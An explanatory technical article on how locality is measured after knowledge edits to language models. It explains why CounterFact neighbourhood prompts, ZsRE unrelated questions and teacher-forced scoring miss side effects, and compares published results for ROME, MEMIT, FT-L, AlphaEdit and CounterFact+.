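# Why standard neighbourhood tests miss the side effects of knowledge edits in language models

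## What a knowledge edit should leave unchanged, and how this is usually tested

Knowledge editing changes one fact stored in a language model without retraining the model. Given a piece of text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). It learns facts during training, so after "The Space Needle is located in the city of", a GPT model assigns a high probability to "Seattle". Some of these facts go out of date, and others were wrong from the start. Retraining a large model to correct a handful of them costs too much, so researchers have built editors, programs that alter the trained weights directly.

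Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). An edit keeps the subject and relation and replaces the object. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) writes this as a change from (s, r, oᶜ) to (s, r, o\*), where s is the edited subject, oᶜ is the old, correct object and o\* is the new one. Everything the edit is not about should stay the same. The degree to which it does is the edit's locality, which many papers call specificity.

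Four editing methods recur throughout the literature, and *MuEdit* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes three of them. ROME changes a single weight matrix in one layer so that the model's internal representation of the subject leads to the new object, while keeping the matrix's output for other stored facts as close to the original as possible. MEMIT relaxes that calculation so that it can write many facts at once, and spreads the change over several layers. AlphaEdit removes any part of the update that would alter the matrix's output for a large sample of facts that should be preserved. The fourth method, FT-L, is ordinary training on the new fact, restricted to one layer and with a limit on how far any weight can change. Researchers use it mainly as a simple baseline. All four methods include some way of limiting side effects, and a locality test has to establish whether it works.

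### Three groups of prompts

*Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) uses the running example of an edit that makes a model place the Louvre in Rome. False edits like this one are convenient for testing because the model is unlikely to have learned the false claim from its training text. If Rome turns up in its answers after the edit, the edit is the likely cause. Six prompts are enough to show what a good edit would do.

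| Prompt | Before the edit | After a good edit | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Louvre is in the city of | Paris | Rome | must change |
| Visitors can find the Louvre in | Paris | Rome | must change |
| The Louvre is in the country of | France | Italy | may change |
| The Mona Lisa hangs in the city of | Paris | Rome, if the painting moved too | may change |
| The Eiffel Tower is in the city of | Paris | Paris | must not change |
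| Barack Obama was born in | Honolulu | Honolulu | must not change |

The model's answers must change for the edited statement and its rewordings. If it still answers "Paris" to these, the edit has failed, which is a separate problem from locality. Any change in its answers to the Eiffel Tower and Obama prompts is damage. The two prompts in the middle are harder to judge.

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2024) named this middle group and gave it its first systematic test in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. They define the ripple effect of an edit as the other facts that a model has to add, change or drop to describe a world in which the edit is true. It can include many facts. An edit that places Rome in France instead of Italy would also place the Colosseum in France and change the language that people speak in Rome, whereas an edit that gives the musician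 Prince another sibling would change few other facts.

They test an edit on six criteria. Four of them call for a change:

- Logical generalization applies rules such as the transitivity of location: if the Louvre is in Rome and Rome is in Italy, the Louvre is in Italy.
- Compositionality I goes through the new object, as in a question about the mayor of the city where the Louvre stands.
- Compositionality II arrives at the edited subject from somewhere else, which is the case of the Mona Lisa.
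- Subject aliasing uses another name for the same thing, here "Musée du Louvre".

The other two require certain facts to stay the same. Preservation concerns relations that can have several objects. If an edit gives Prince a new sibling, his old siblings should remain his siblings. Relation specificity concerns other facts about the edited subject, such as the year the Louvre opened, which does not depend on the city it is in.

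Cohen and colleagues kept only edits that had succeeded and questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand, so a perfect editor would score 100% on every test. On GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), ROME scored 26.5% on logical generalization and MEMIT 29.0%. On relation specificity, they scored 37.6% and 39.1%. The relation specificity scores are more worrying for locality, because they show that after a successful ROME edit, the model still correctly answered fewer than two in five of the questions about the edited subject that the edit should have left alone.

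Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, found much the same on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They split the related facts into those that should change with the edit and those that should stay the same. Averaged over five editing methods, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed with the edit did, but 64.7% of those that should have stayed the same lost their original answer. AlphaEdit, the method with the most explicit protection for existing facts, had the highest rate of unwanted change, at 71.2%.

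These figures all depend on how someone has decided to group the facts. Suppose an edit places the Louvre in Rome, and the model is then asked which river flows past it. If the edit means that the building has moved, the Tiber is correct and the Seine is a failure to follow through. If the edit is meant to correct only one line in a database, "Tiber" is a side effect. Cohen and colleagues made these decisions by hand. For each of the 54 relations in their benchmark, they listed the relations that depend on it and wrote a rule for working out the new answer. They put any relation missing from the list in the group that should stay the same. A researcher using a different list would find a different amount of damage in the same edited model. Cohen and colleagues concede that it is unclear how to determine automatically which facts an edit should affect.

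So damage is partly a matter of definition, though I wouldn't make too much of this. Huang and colleagues' method needs such neighbourhoods for every edit, and they had a sample of 200 edits per dataset audited.

Huang and colleagues report that about 95% of the facts marked as "should stay" were marked correctly, as were about 93% of those marked as "should follow", so most cases are not contentious. The ambiguity affects only facts linked to the edited subject, since no reading of the Louvre edit affects where Obama was born. The standard locality test avoids the problem by using only questions whose answers nobody would expect the edit to change.

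### Building the standard test from one record

The standard test comes from CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues released with ROME. It holds 21,919 records, each with a false edit and the prompts for testing it. The first record is about the French actress Danielle Darrieux. Its edit prompt is "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", and the edit changes the object from French to English.

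Each record starts from a true fact in ParaRel, an older collection that supplies several hand-written sentence templates for every relation. The new object comes from other facts in the collection with the same relation, so one language replaces another. Two further prompts rephrase the edited fact to check that the edit doesn't depend on one exact wording.

Then come the neighbours. A query to WikiData, a public database of facts, returns entities that share both the relation and the old object with the edited subject. For Darrieux these are other people whose mother tongue is French. The builders put the names into the templates for "mother tongue" and drew ten of the resulting prompts at random. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues print the full set for this record. It uses five sentence patterns, with a name in place of the dots:

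| Pattern | Names |
|---|---|
| The mother tongue of … is | Léon Blum, François Bayrou |
| The native language of … is | Montesquieu, Raymond Barre, François Bayrou |
| … is a native speaker of | Michel Rocard, Jacques Chaban-Delmas |
| …, speaker of | Maurice Genevoix, Melchior de Vogüé |
| …, a native | François Bayrou |

These are the neighbourhood prompts. They were sampled by prompt rather than by person, so the ten cover only eight people, and Bayrou appears three times. The correct continuation is "French" for all ten, both before and after the edit.

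Scoring a prompt requires the probabilities that the edited model gives to the old object, P\*(oᶜ), and to the new one, P\*(o\*). Meng and colleagues derive two measures from them.

- The neighbourhood score (NS) is the share of neighbourhood prompts for which P\*(oᶜ) > P\*(o\*).
- The neighbourhood magnitude (NM) is the average of P\*(oᶜ) − P\*(o\*).

Suppose the edited model, given the prompt about Blum, assigns a probability of 30% to "French" and 2% to "English". The prompt counts as a success and contributes 28 percentage points to the magnitude. If the model then assigns 3% to "French" and 4% to "English" after "François Bayrou, a native", that prompt counts as a failure and contributes minus one point. If the other eight prompts give the same result as Blum's, the record has an NS of 90% and an NM of 25.1 points.

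Real magnitudes are much smaller. Before any edit, GPT-2 XL has an NS of 78.1% and an NM of 5.0 points on CounterFact, and GPT-J has 83.0% and 7.3 points. The unedited models fail about a fifth of the test because they never had all of these facts right. Reports should give this baseline next to any edited model's score. For example, an NS of 75% on GPT-2 XL is a loss of about three points from the baseline of 78.1%.

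An editor that changes nothing would keep its NS perfectly intact, so the measure is of little use alone. Meng and colleagues combine it with two others. The efficacy score (ES) is the share of edits after which the new object is likelier than the old one on the edit prompt itself, and the paraphrase score (PS) is the same share on the reworded prompts. The overall score S is the harmonic mean of the three:

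S = 3 / (1/ES + 1/PS + 1/NS)

S is a harmonic mean, so one low score pulls it down more than it would an ordinary average. Plain fine-tuning of one layer of GPT-2 XL, with no cap on the weights, had an ES of 100%, a PS of 87.9% and an NS of 40.4%. The ordinary average of these is 76.1, but S is 65.1. FT-L had a similar S of 66.9. Its NS was higher, at 70.3%, but it carried the new fact over to only 48.7% of the paraphrases. ROME had an S of 89.2, with an NS of 75.4%. The unedited model has an S of only 30.5 because it contains none of the edits.

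### The other dataset: unrelated questions

Most papers report a second locality figure from ZsRE, a question-answering dataset that editing researchers adopted before CounterFact existed. Its edits are true facts. In one record, the question is what year the Panzer 58, a Swiss tank, entered service, and the edit supplies the answer, 1958. A reworded question tests generalization. The same record tests locality with the question "When did the wave hill walk off end", which refers to a strike by Aboriginal stockmen in Australia. The expected answer is 16 August 1975.

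The tank and the strike are unrelated by design. According to *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026), ZsRE's locality questions come from Natural Questions, a separate set of general-knowledge questions, and lie outside the scope of the edits. The question paired with an edit can be on any topic, whereas CounterFact uses the closest subjects available.

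Papers also differ in what they count as a correct answer. Meng and colleagues measured how often the edited model gave the true answer to the unrelated question. The formula in *MoEEdit* (2026) compares the edited model's most likely answer with the model's answer before the edit, and *KLOD* (2026) also describes the questions as a check on whether the earlier prediction stays the same. Unedited GPT-2 XL scores 24.2% under the first rule, whereas any unedited model scores 100% under the second because it is compared with itself. ZsRE locality figures from different papers may therefore not be on the same scale.

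Under the first rule, at least, the ZsRE score barely changes from one editor to another. Meng and colleagues ran seven editors on GPT-2 XL, and all scored between 23.2% and 24.9%. Unrestricted fine-tuning scored 23.2%, one point below the unedited model, but on CounterFact it lowered the NS from 78.1% to 40.4%. MEND, an editor that trains a second network to produce the weight changes, scored almost the same as the unedited model on ZsRE (24.1%) but fell to 37.9% on CounterFact. They concluded that the ZsRE score is not a sensitive measure of damage, because its questions are drawn from a vast range of possible facts, while an edit is most likely to affect facts about related subjects.

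### Why neighbours looked like the hardest case

That contrast is the best argument for the CounterFact design, and it was a good argument in 2022. A model represents each subject as a vector, a long list of numbers, and similar subjects have similar vectors. An editor such as ROME changes a matrix that multiplies these vectors. If the change alters the output for Darrieux, it will also alter the output for any subject whose vector points in nearly the same direction, and other native speakers of French are plausible candidates. Meng and colleagues chose neighbours over random subjects because they expected neighbours to be close to the edited subject in the model's internal space, and so the most likely to be affected by the edit.

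Editing methods of the time failed in this way. After an edit with MEND changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model also wrote that the physicist Robert Millikan worked in medicine. Unrestricted fine-tuning of GPT-J gave an NS of 10.3%, which means that the new object had become more probable than the old one for about nine neighbours in ten. An editing method that made the model answer "English" for everyone's mother tongue would get full marks for efficacy and paraphrases but would fail the neighbourhood prompts.

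The design also has practical advantages. Darrieux's mother tongue implies nothing about Blum's, so the answers to these prompts must not change, and nobody has to decide whether a change is a legitimate ripple effect. Neighbours for thousands of edits can be drawn automatically from WikiData, and the results can be scored without anyone reading or grading text. But the design depends on the assumption that an edit which leaves its nearest neighbours unchanged will also leave everything further away unchanged.

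Researchers still describe the test in these terms. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) calls CounterFact the harder of the two benchmarks because its locality prompts use closely related entities with the same relation, and so test whether an edit stays confined to the intended fact.

### What editing papers report in 2026

The locality measures have hardly changed since 2022, although the models and the number of edits have. The ROME results above come from testing one edit at a time. Current papers typically report results after a thousand or more facts have been written into the same model in successive batches.

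*MetaKE* (Liu, Gao and Wu, 2026) is a typical case. It reports efficacy, generalization, specificity, fluency and consistency on CounterFact, and the first three of these on ZsRE, after 2,000 edits made in batches of 100. On Meta's 8-billion-parameter LLaMA3, its editor has a CounterFact specificity of 78.75, against 77.16 for AlphaEdit and 48.61 for ROME. Part of the evidence for the new method is therefore a lead of about a point and a half on neighbourhood prompts. The main table has no row for the unedited model, so a reader cannot tell from it how much of the 21-point shortfall from a perfect score the edits caused. The AlphaEdit reproducibility study, which uses the same 2,000 edits in batches of 100, does give results from before the edits.

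In *SCAN*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) use three newer models, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, and add a third dataset, WikiFactDiff. Their main measures after 1,000 edits are again reliability, generalization and locality. They also run the edited models on general benchmarks such as MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and Liu, Gao and Wu run similar tests. General benchmarks are probably the most common addition to the old scores. They detect a model that has collapsed, but are much less likely to detect one that has acquired a few hundred odd associations.

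Liang and colleagues edit LLaMA3 on five different kinds of task in succession and report locality for two of them. On ZsRE, one of the two, their method scores 0.63 and AlphaEdit 0.45. Their column headings use "Specificity" for the success of the edit and "Locality" for locality, whereas most of the other papers use "specificity" to mean locality. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* calls locality "Neighborhood", including on ZsRE, whose questions are not about neighbours.

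Even researchers who study ripple effects still report the standard test scores. Huang and colleagues present a full table of CounterFact and ZsRE results, where their editor improves on the best earlier CounterFact specificity by 2.2% to 2.6%, depending on the model. In an appendix, they also report how far each edit shifted the model's overall output, using KL divergence (a measure of the distance between two probability distributions) and the overlap between the most likely next tokens before and after the edit.

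## What the neighbourhood score cannot register

A perfect neighbourhood score does not show that an edit left everything else unchanged, because of five choices built into the score. The prompts never mention the edited subject, and they all share one relation and one answer. The scoring uses only two words of the model's output, marks each prompt as a pass or a fail, and treats the dataset's answer as correct instead of the model's own answer before the edit.

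### The prompts

The locality test for the Darrieux edit uses prompts about Blum, Bayrou and Montesquieu. Danielle Darrieux's name occurs only in the prompts that check whether the edit worked. But an editor like ROME computes its change from the vector that represents the subject's name, so side effects are likely in text containing that name. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues give an example from GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters). After a ROME edit changed the Louvre's location to Rome, mentioning the Louvre was enough to make the model finish "Obama was born in" with "Rome". More neighbourhood prompts would not have exposed this error, because none of them would have mentioned the Louvre.

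The prompts also cover very little. The score does not change if the Darrieux edit makes the model answer "English" for native speakers of German, or changes its answer about Blum's birthplace. It also does not change if the model gets Darrieux's profession or date of birth wrong, although Cohen and colleagues found that edits badly damage the model's knowledge of other facts about the edited subject.

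Because all ten prompts share the answer "French", even an edit that made the model answer "French" to every question on any topic would score 100%, since "French" would rank above "English" on each prompt.

### Two words out of a whole vocabulary

Suppose a model knows only four words, and an edit has moved the Louvre to Rome. One neighbourhood prompt asks for the city of the Musée Cernuschi, a small museum in Paris. These are invented probabilities for the next word:

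| Next word | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Rome | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Vatican | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Lyon | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Paris is more likely than Rome both before and after the edit, so the prompt passes both times, and the neighbourhood magnitude stays at 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. Neither measure registers that 40% of the probability has shifted from Lyon to Vatican, changing the model's top answer. "Vatican" is a realistic choice because, in the Louvre example, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues found that mentioning the museum raised the model's scores for words related to Rome, including this one.

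In the example, the model was wrong to begin with and "Paris" never had the highest probability. The old object is usually not the top answer in real tests either. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) scored three unedited models on locality prompts from MCF, a version of CounterFact for making many edits at once. They counted how often the model's output was exactly the old object, and how often the model merely gave the old object a higher probability than the new one.

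| Unedited model | Output is exactly the old object | Old object likelier than new |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 10.5% | 77.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.8% | 85.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 21.3% | 89.3% |

On roughly seven prompts in ten, the model passes the two-answer comparison even though it would have written something else. Sometimes that output is harmless, such as "the" or a longer phrasing of the correct answer. But when it is a rival answer, an edit can replace it with another rival without changing the score.

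Meng and colleagues report a case of this kind. When they used plain fine-tuning instead of MEND to change Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that Robert Millikan studied the physical and biological aspects of the human mind. The edit evidently affected Millikan, but the field the model gave him is neither "physics" nor "medicine", the two words that a neighbourhood score would compare.

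### Pass or fail

The score discards most of the information even in the two probabilities it uses. If the old object's probability drops from 0.60 to 0.05 and the new object's rises from 0.01 to 0.04, the prompt passes both before and after the edit. The neighbourhood magnitude does capture this change, falling from 0.59 to 0.01, but it is averaged over prompts, so a gain on one can cancel a loss on another.

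Counting passes has the same weakness. If an edit makes the model pass five tests it used to fail and fail five it used to pass, the score stays the same even though ten results have changed.

Liu, Xu and colleagues argue that a yes-or-no verdict will be either too strict or too lenient, because a model's behaviour changes by degrees. The two-answer comparison is lenient. When they weakened MEMIT's protection of other facts ten-thousandfold, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's pass rate on MCF fell by only 2.6 points.

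Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, found a similar leniency when they measured edit success. They wrote 10,000 facts into GPT-J with MEMIT and then trained the model further with LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning. On CounterFact, where an edit counts as successful if the new object is more likely than the old one, success fell by 4.8 points. On ZsRE, where the model has to produce the new answer, it fell by 30.1 points. They think the difference in scoring probably explains the gap. The edits also differ between the two datasets, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of scoring.

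### The dataset's answer as the standard

Locality is about what an edit changes, but the neighbourhood score compares the edited model with WikiData, not with the unedited model. Before the edit to Curie's field, GPT-2 XL already wrongly described Millikan as an astronomer. A perfectly local edit should leave that error in place, and ROME's edit did. But if the standard is the correct answer, "physics", an edit that preserves the error looks no better than one that replaces astronomy with chemistry.

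This choice of standard also lets an edited model outscore the original. Cheng and colleagues report a neighbourhood score of 69.0% for unedited Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, and 76.6% after 100 AlphaEdit edits. When they then fine-tuned only the edited layers, the score rose to 83.6%, while the share of edits still in force fell from 96% to 66%. The score therefore does not measure how much of its original behaviour the model kept, because such a measure could not rise above its starting point.

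### An audit of an unedited model

Liu, Xu and colleagues tested how often these problems arise in practice, using a model that nobody had edited so that editing could not have caused any shortfall. The model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a version of Llama 3 that is trained to follow instructions and is common in editing research. They sampled 2,000 locality questions from ZsRE and 2,000 from MCF. The model answered every question freely, and GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, judged whether each reply agreed with the dataset's answer. They split each sample into two groups according to this judgement and applied the usual locality scores to each group separately.

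| | Share of queries | Exact match | Token accuracy | Two-answer comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE, model agrees with dataset | 33% | 0.5% | 40.6% | not applicable |
| ZsRE, model disagrees | 67% | 0.0% | 37.6% | not applicable |
| MCF, model agrees with dataset | 51% | 35.7% | not reported | 97.6% |
| MCF, model disagrees | 49% | 0.0% | not reported | 81.2% |

ZsRE has no two-answer comparison because its locality questions have no paired false answer.

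The first column shows that the model's replies disagreed with ZsRE's answers on two-thirds of the questions before any edit. For those questions, the dataset's answer is the wrong baseline for measuring how an edit affects the reply.

Exact match requires the model to produce the dataset's answer token for token. One ZsRE question asks who played Desmond Doss's father in the film *Hacksaw Ridge*, and the dataset's answer is "Hugo Weaving". A model that replies "The role was played by Hugo Weaving" is correct but fails the test. So does a model that writes "MIT" where the dataset has "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". Instruction-tuned models tend to answer in sentences, which is presumably why only 0.5% of the replies that agreed with the dataset, about three out of 660, also matched it exactly. Because the score starts so close to zero, it can barely fall when an edit does damage.

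Exact match can rise after editing, however, as it did from 0.2% to 10.0% after 2,000 ZsRE edits with AdaEdit, an editor that builds on MEMIT. One plausible reason is that the edits consist of questions with bare answers, and the model learned to reply in that form.

On MCF, the two-answer comparison is too lenient. It passed 97.6% of the queries that the model got right, as it should, but also 81.2% of those that it got wrong. Overall, about 90 of every 100 queries pass, and the model's own answer disagreed with the dataset on about 40 of those 90.

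Liu, Xu and colleagues may go too far in treating these 40 as cases where the model lacks the knowledge. CounterFact's prompts are unfinished sentences, and some have other natural endings. A model that continues "François Bayrou, a native" with "of the Pyrenees" has not given the dataset's answer, but it may still have learned that Bayrou speaks French, in which case its preference for "French" over "English" reflects real knowledge. The split also depends on the judgment of one small model. Still, the pass rate shows that the comparison is a poor guide to what the model would write.

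### Credit for fluent phrases

The remaining ZsRE figure, 37.6%, is the strangest. It is the token accuracy on questions where the model's own answer disagreed with the dataset.

Token accuracy relies on teacher forcing. The scoring program gives the model the question together with the complete correct answer. At each position in the answer, the program checks whether the model gives the correct token the highest probability, based on the question and the correct tokens before it. The score is the share of positions that pass this check.

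Suppose the correct answer to a question about someone's employer is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology", and each word counts as one token. A model that has no information about this person might have answered "Google", so it gets the first token wrong. The program then supplies "Massachusetts", and the model correctly predicts "Institute", then "of", then "Technology". The model scores 75% because it can complete the university's name.

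Fluency can hide damage in the same way. If the model knew the right employer before an edit and would say "Google" afterwards, its token accuracy on this question drops only from 100% to 75%, even though its answer is now completely wrong. In the audit, token accuracy was only three points higher when the model agreed with the dataset's answer than when it didn't (40.6% against 37.6%).

The two-answer comparison has a related problem when answers are longer than one token. The probability of an answer y to a question q is a product, which in logarithms becomes a sum over its tokens:

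log P(y | q) = Σₜ log P(yₜ | q, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Each term after the first depends on the answer's earlier words as well as on the question. Suppose the old object is "Illinois Institute of Technology" and the new one is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". Given the question, the model assigns a probability of 0.04 to "Illinois" as the first word and 0.01 to "Massachusetts". But it gives "Institute" a probability of 0.5 after "Massachusetts" and only 0.1 after "Illinois", and "of Technology" is certain in both cases. The total probability is 0.004 for the old object and 0.005 for the new one, so the prompt fails. If the two universities were swapped, the same bias would make the prompt pass even though the question favours the first word of the new object.

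Many CounterFact objects are single words like "French", which have no later tokens to benefit. For these, a general bias toward common words could have much the same effect. If the new object is a rare word, the model may give the old one a higher probability whatever the prompt is.

The oldest ZsRE results may also be token accuracies. Liu, Xu and colleagues found that unedited GPT-2 XL had an exact match of 0% and a token accuracy of 24.9%. Meng and colleagues' ZsRE locality score for the same model was 24.2%, so close to 24.9% that it is probably a token accuracy as well. That would help to explain why the score barely changed from one editor to another. Much of a token accuracy score comes from finishing phrases, which a model can still do unless an edit damages it badly.

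*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares teacher-forced scoring with a test closer to ordinary use. In that test, the model receives the question with a short instruction and generates its own answer and stopping point, and another language model grades the result. After 1,000 sequential ZsRE edits with FT-M, a variant of fine-tuning, Mistral-7B's locality was 81.3% under teacher-forced scoring and 18.7% under the alternative. For Llama-2-7B-chat, the figures were 58.3% and 3.6%.

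The whole gap cannot be attributed to teacher forcing, because the two procedures differ in several ways. Yang and colleagues tested these differences separately for edit success on Llama-3-8B. With the instruction in place and everything else unchanged, replacing teacher forcing with the model's own output lowered ROME's success rate from 93.0% to 85.1%. It lowered the rate of WISE, an editor that keeps new facts in a separate memory, from 83.8% to 59.2%. Letting the model decide when to stop had a much larger effect on ROME, lowering its rate from 78.3% to 55.6%.

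Teacher forcing sometimes gives a lower locality score than the alternative. After single CounterFact edits with WISE, locality was 83–85% under teacher forcing and 93–97% under the alternative, depending on the model. Token matching probably penalised some answers in these tests that the judge accepted.

### Scoring the top-ranked answer instead

An obvious repair is to count a locality prompt as correct only if the dataset's answer has the highest probability of all, instead of comparing two probabilities. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization*, arguing that comparing probabilities overestimates how well editors perform.

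The stricter score fixes the two-word problem wherever the model was right to begin with. If "Paris" was the top answer and "Vatican" overtakes it, the prompt now fails. The score can also register heavy losses. In tests on GPT-2 XL, locality fell from 10.6% to 4.1% after 10,000 CounterFact edits made one at a time with RECT, an editor that discards the smallest changes in each update. The model lost about three-fifths of the answers it had right before.

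The starting value of 10.6% reveals the next difficulty. GPT-J starts at 14.3%. On the other 85 to 90 prompts in every hundred, the unedited model already fails, and an edit can replace its answer with any other wrong answer at no cost. The four-word example is one of these prompts:

| Score | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Paris likelier than Rome | yes | yes |
| Probability of Paris minus that of Rome | 0.20 | 0.20 |
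| Top answer is the dataset's (Paris) | no | no |
| Top answer is the model's own earlier one (Lyon) | yes | no |

Only the last row changes. Reading the top-ranked answer is therefore not enough unless the standard of comparison changes as well.

Liu, Liu and colleagues could not apply their strict matching rule to locality on ZsRE. They explain that models often fail to give the answer in the exact format the dataset expects, which makes strict matching "infeasible" and puts locality close to zero, as the audit also found. So they went back to teacher-forced token accuracy for ZsRE locality, using the code released with AlphaEdit. On this score, unedited GPT-2 XL gets 24.3%. After 10,000 ZsRE edits with RECT, it gets 24.1% when the edits are again made one at a time, and 24.5% when they are made in batches of 200. ZsRE edits may do less damage than CounterFact edits, but a score that rewards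 phrase completion cannot show whether they do.

*MoEEdit* and *KLOD* use the model's own earlier answer as the standard, as does the ZsRE formula that Liu, Gao and Wu give for MetaKE. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) likewise counts any deviation from the original response as a violation of locality. This standard doesn't penalise an edit for mistakes the model already made, but it can count a harmless rewording as damage.

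The neighbourhood score is still pass or fail, so a top answer whose probability drops from 90% to 40% counts as unchanged if it stays in first place. Detecting this drop requires comparing all the probabilities before and after the edit, for instance with KL divergence. Even with better scoring, none of the ten neighbourhood prompts for the Darrieux edit mentions Danielle Darrieux.

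## Mentioning the edited subject before an unrelated prompt

CounterFact+ adds the edited subject's missing name to every prompt. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues built it after noticing cases like the Louvre edit, where mentioning the museum made GPT-2 medium place Obama's birth in Rome. They call a fact that affects answers about other subjects in this way a "loud fact". The Obama sentence was hand-picked, so they needed a way to produce similar prompts for thousands of edits.

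They did this by taking each neighbourhood prompt and placing the edited statement in front of it:

| Test | Prompt |
|---|---|
| CounterFact | The native language of Montesquieu is |
| CounterFact+ | The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is |

"French" is the correct answer both times. All ten Darrieux prompts get the same opening sentence, and the neighbourhood score still measures how often "French" is more probable than "English". Anyone with CounterFact can build the new prompts by joining two pieces of text.

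CounterFact+ differs from the Obama example in two ways. It tests only neighbours, which share the edited fact's relation and old object, so it does not show whether the edit changes the model's answer to a question about Obama. Its opening sentence also contains the new object as well as the edited subject, which gives the model a wrong answer to copy.

### The scores on three models

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues made one edit at a time in GPT-2 medium, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and also ran both tests on the unedited models. The last column of the table below is the edited model's drop minus the unedited model's drop. For ROME on GPT-J, the difference is 0.46 − 0.20 = 0.26, or 26 extra failures per hundred prompts.

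| Model and editor | NS on CounterFact | NS on CounterFact+ | Drop | Excess over the unedited model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium, unedited | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.29 | |
| FT-L | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| ROME | 0.72 | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.26 | |
| FT-L | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| ROME | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| MEMIT | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
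| GPT-J, unedited | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.20 | |
| FT-L | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| MEMIT | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.22 |

On the standard test, ROME and MEMIT come within four points of the unedited model in every case, but they fall far behind it with the prefix. The prefix also changes how the methods rank. On GPT-2 XL, MEMIT is first, ROME second and FT-L last on the standard test, but FT-L is first on CounterFact+. On GPT-J, FT-L and ROME tie at 0.79 without the prefix and are 21 points apart with it. MEMIT stays ahead of ROME on both tests.

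The excess measures only the damage that the standard test missed. FT-L's excess on GPT-2 medium is just 0.02 because the standard test had already detected most of the damage, a fall from 0.75 to 0.52. Comparing the edited and unedited models on the prefixed prompts alone gives the total damage, which is 25 points for FT-L and 35 for ROME.

FT-L also ranks first partly because its edits are weak. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) repeated the test in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, as part of a benchmark called EVOKE, where it is called Prefix Distraction and has 10,310 prompts. Their GPT-J scores are within about two points of the ones above. They also tested the edits on reworded prompts, where the new object scored higher than the old one 99.3% of the time with ROME but only 45.4% with FT-L. When they loosened FT-L's limit on weight changes, its edits carried over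 better to reworded prompts and its side effects grew. They conclude that FT-L's good locality scores mean little, which seems right, because an edit that fails when the question is reworded is also less likely to affect other prompts.

MEMIT is a second case of the same trade-off. Zhang and colleagues found that too many of its edits failed on GPT-2 XL, so they raised the cap on how far an edit may move the model's representation of the subject. ROME, whose settings they did not change, scored 15.2% on the prefixed prompts, close to the table's 0.14. MEMIT scored 20.6%, well below the table's 0.32, but its score on plain neighbourhood prompts was 77.8%, almost the same as before. The stronger edits probably account for most of the 11-point difference, which the standard test did not detect.

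### Would any model copy the new object?

The obvious objection to CounterFact+ is that its opening sentence is false and ends with the word that counts as the wrong answer. Language models tend to repeat words they have just read, and Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues themselves suggest this recency bias as a reason why unedited models do worse with the prefix. Unedited GPT-J fails 37% of prompts with the prefix, against 17% without it. Taken alone, ROME's score of 0.33 therefore overstates the edit's side effects, because GPT-J makes many of these errors without the edit.

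EVOKE makes it possible to see the copying directly, because Zhang and colleagues report the average probability of each answer. These are their figures for GPT-J:

| | Correct answer, plain | Correct answer, with prefix | New object, plain | New object, with prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 9.4% | 17.1% | 0.3% | 4.6% |
| FT-L | 9.7% | 18.0% | 1.4% | 7.1% |
| MEMIT | 9.1% | 14.8% | 1.0% | 18.3% |
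| ROME | 8.4% | 12.6% | 2.5% | 26.1% |

So the objection is partly correct. The prefix makes the new object about fifteen times as likely in an unedited model. But it also nearly doubles the probability of the correct answer, presumably because the first sentence shows the model what kind of word to supply.

On neighbourhood prompts, adding the prefix to unedited GPT-J raises the old object's average probability lead over the new one from 0.07 to 0.11, even though more prompts fail. The prefix increases the lead a lot on some prompts but makes the new object more probable than the old one on others. After a ROME edit, adding the prefix lowers the average lead from 0.05 to −0.12, so the new object is on average 12 percentage points more probable than the correct answer. With MEMIT the lead falls from 0.07 to −0.02, and with FT-L it rises from 0.07 to 0.09. ROME does worst on GPT-2 XL, where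 the lead with the prefix is −0.38.

In the table, the prefix adds about 4 points to the new object's probability in the unedited model and about 24 points after a ROME edit. Ordinary copying cannot explain a gap that large, which rules out the simple version of the objection, that any model would have failed as badly.

Subtracting the baseline does not show why the edited model fails more often, because it assumes that both models copy from the prompt equally readily, and they may not. The sentence about Darrieux contradicts what the unedited model learned in training but agrees with the claim stored in the edited model's weights. A model may repeat a word more readily from a sentence that agrees with what it has stored.

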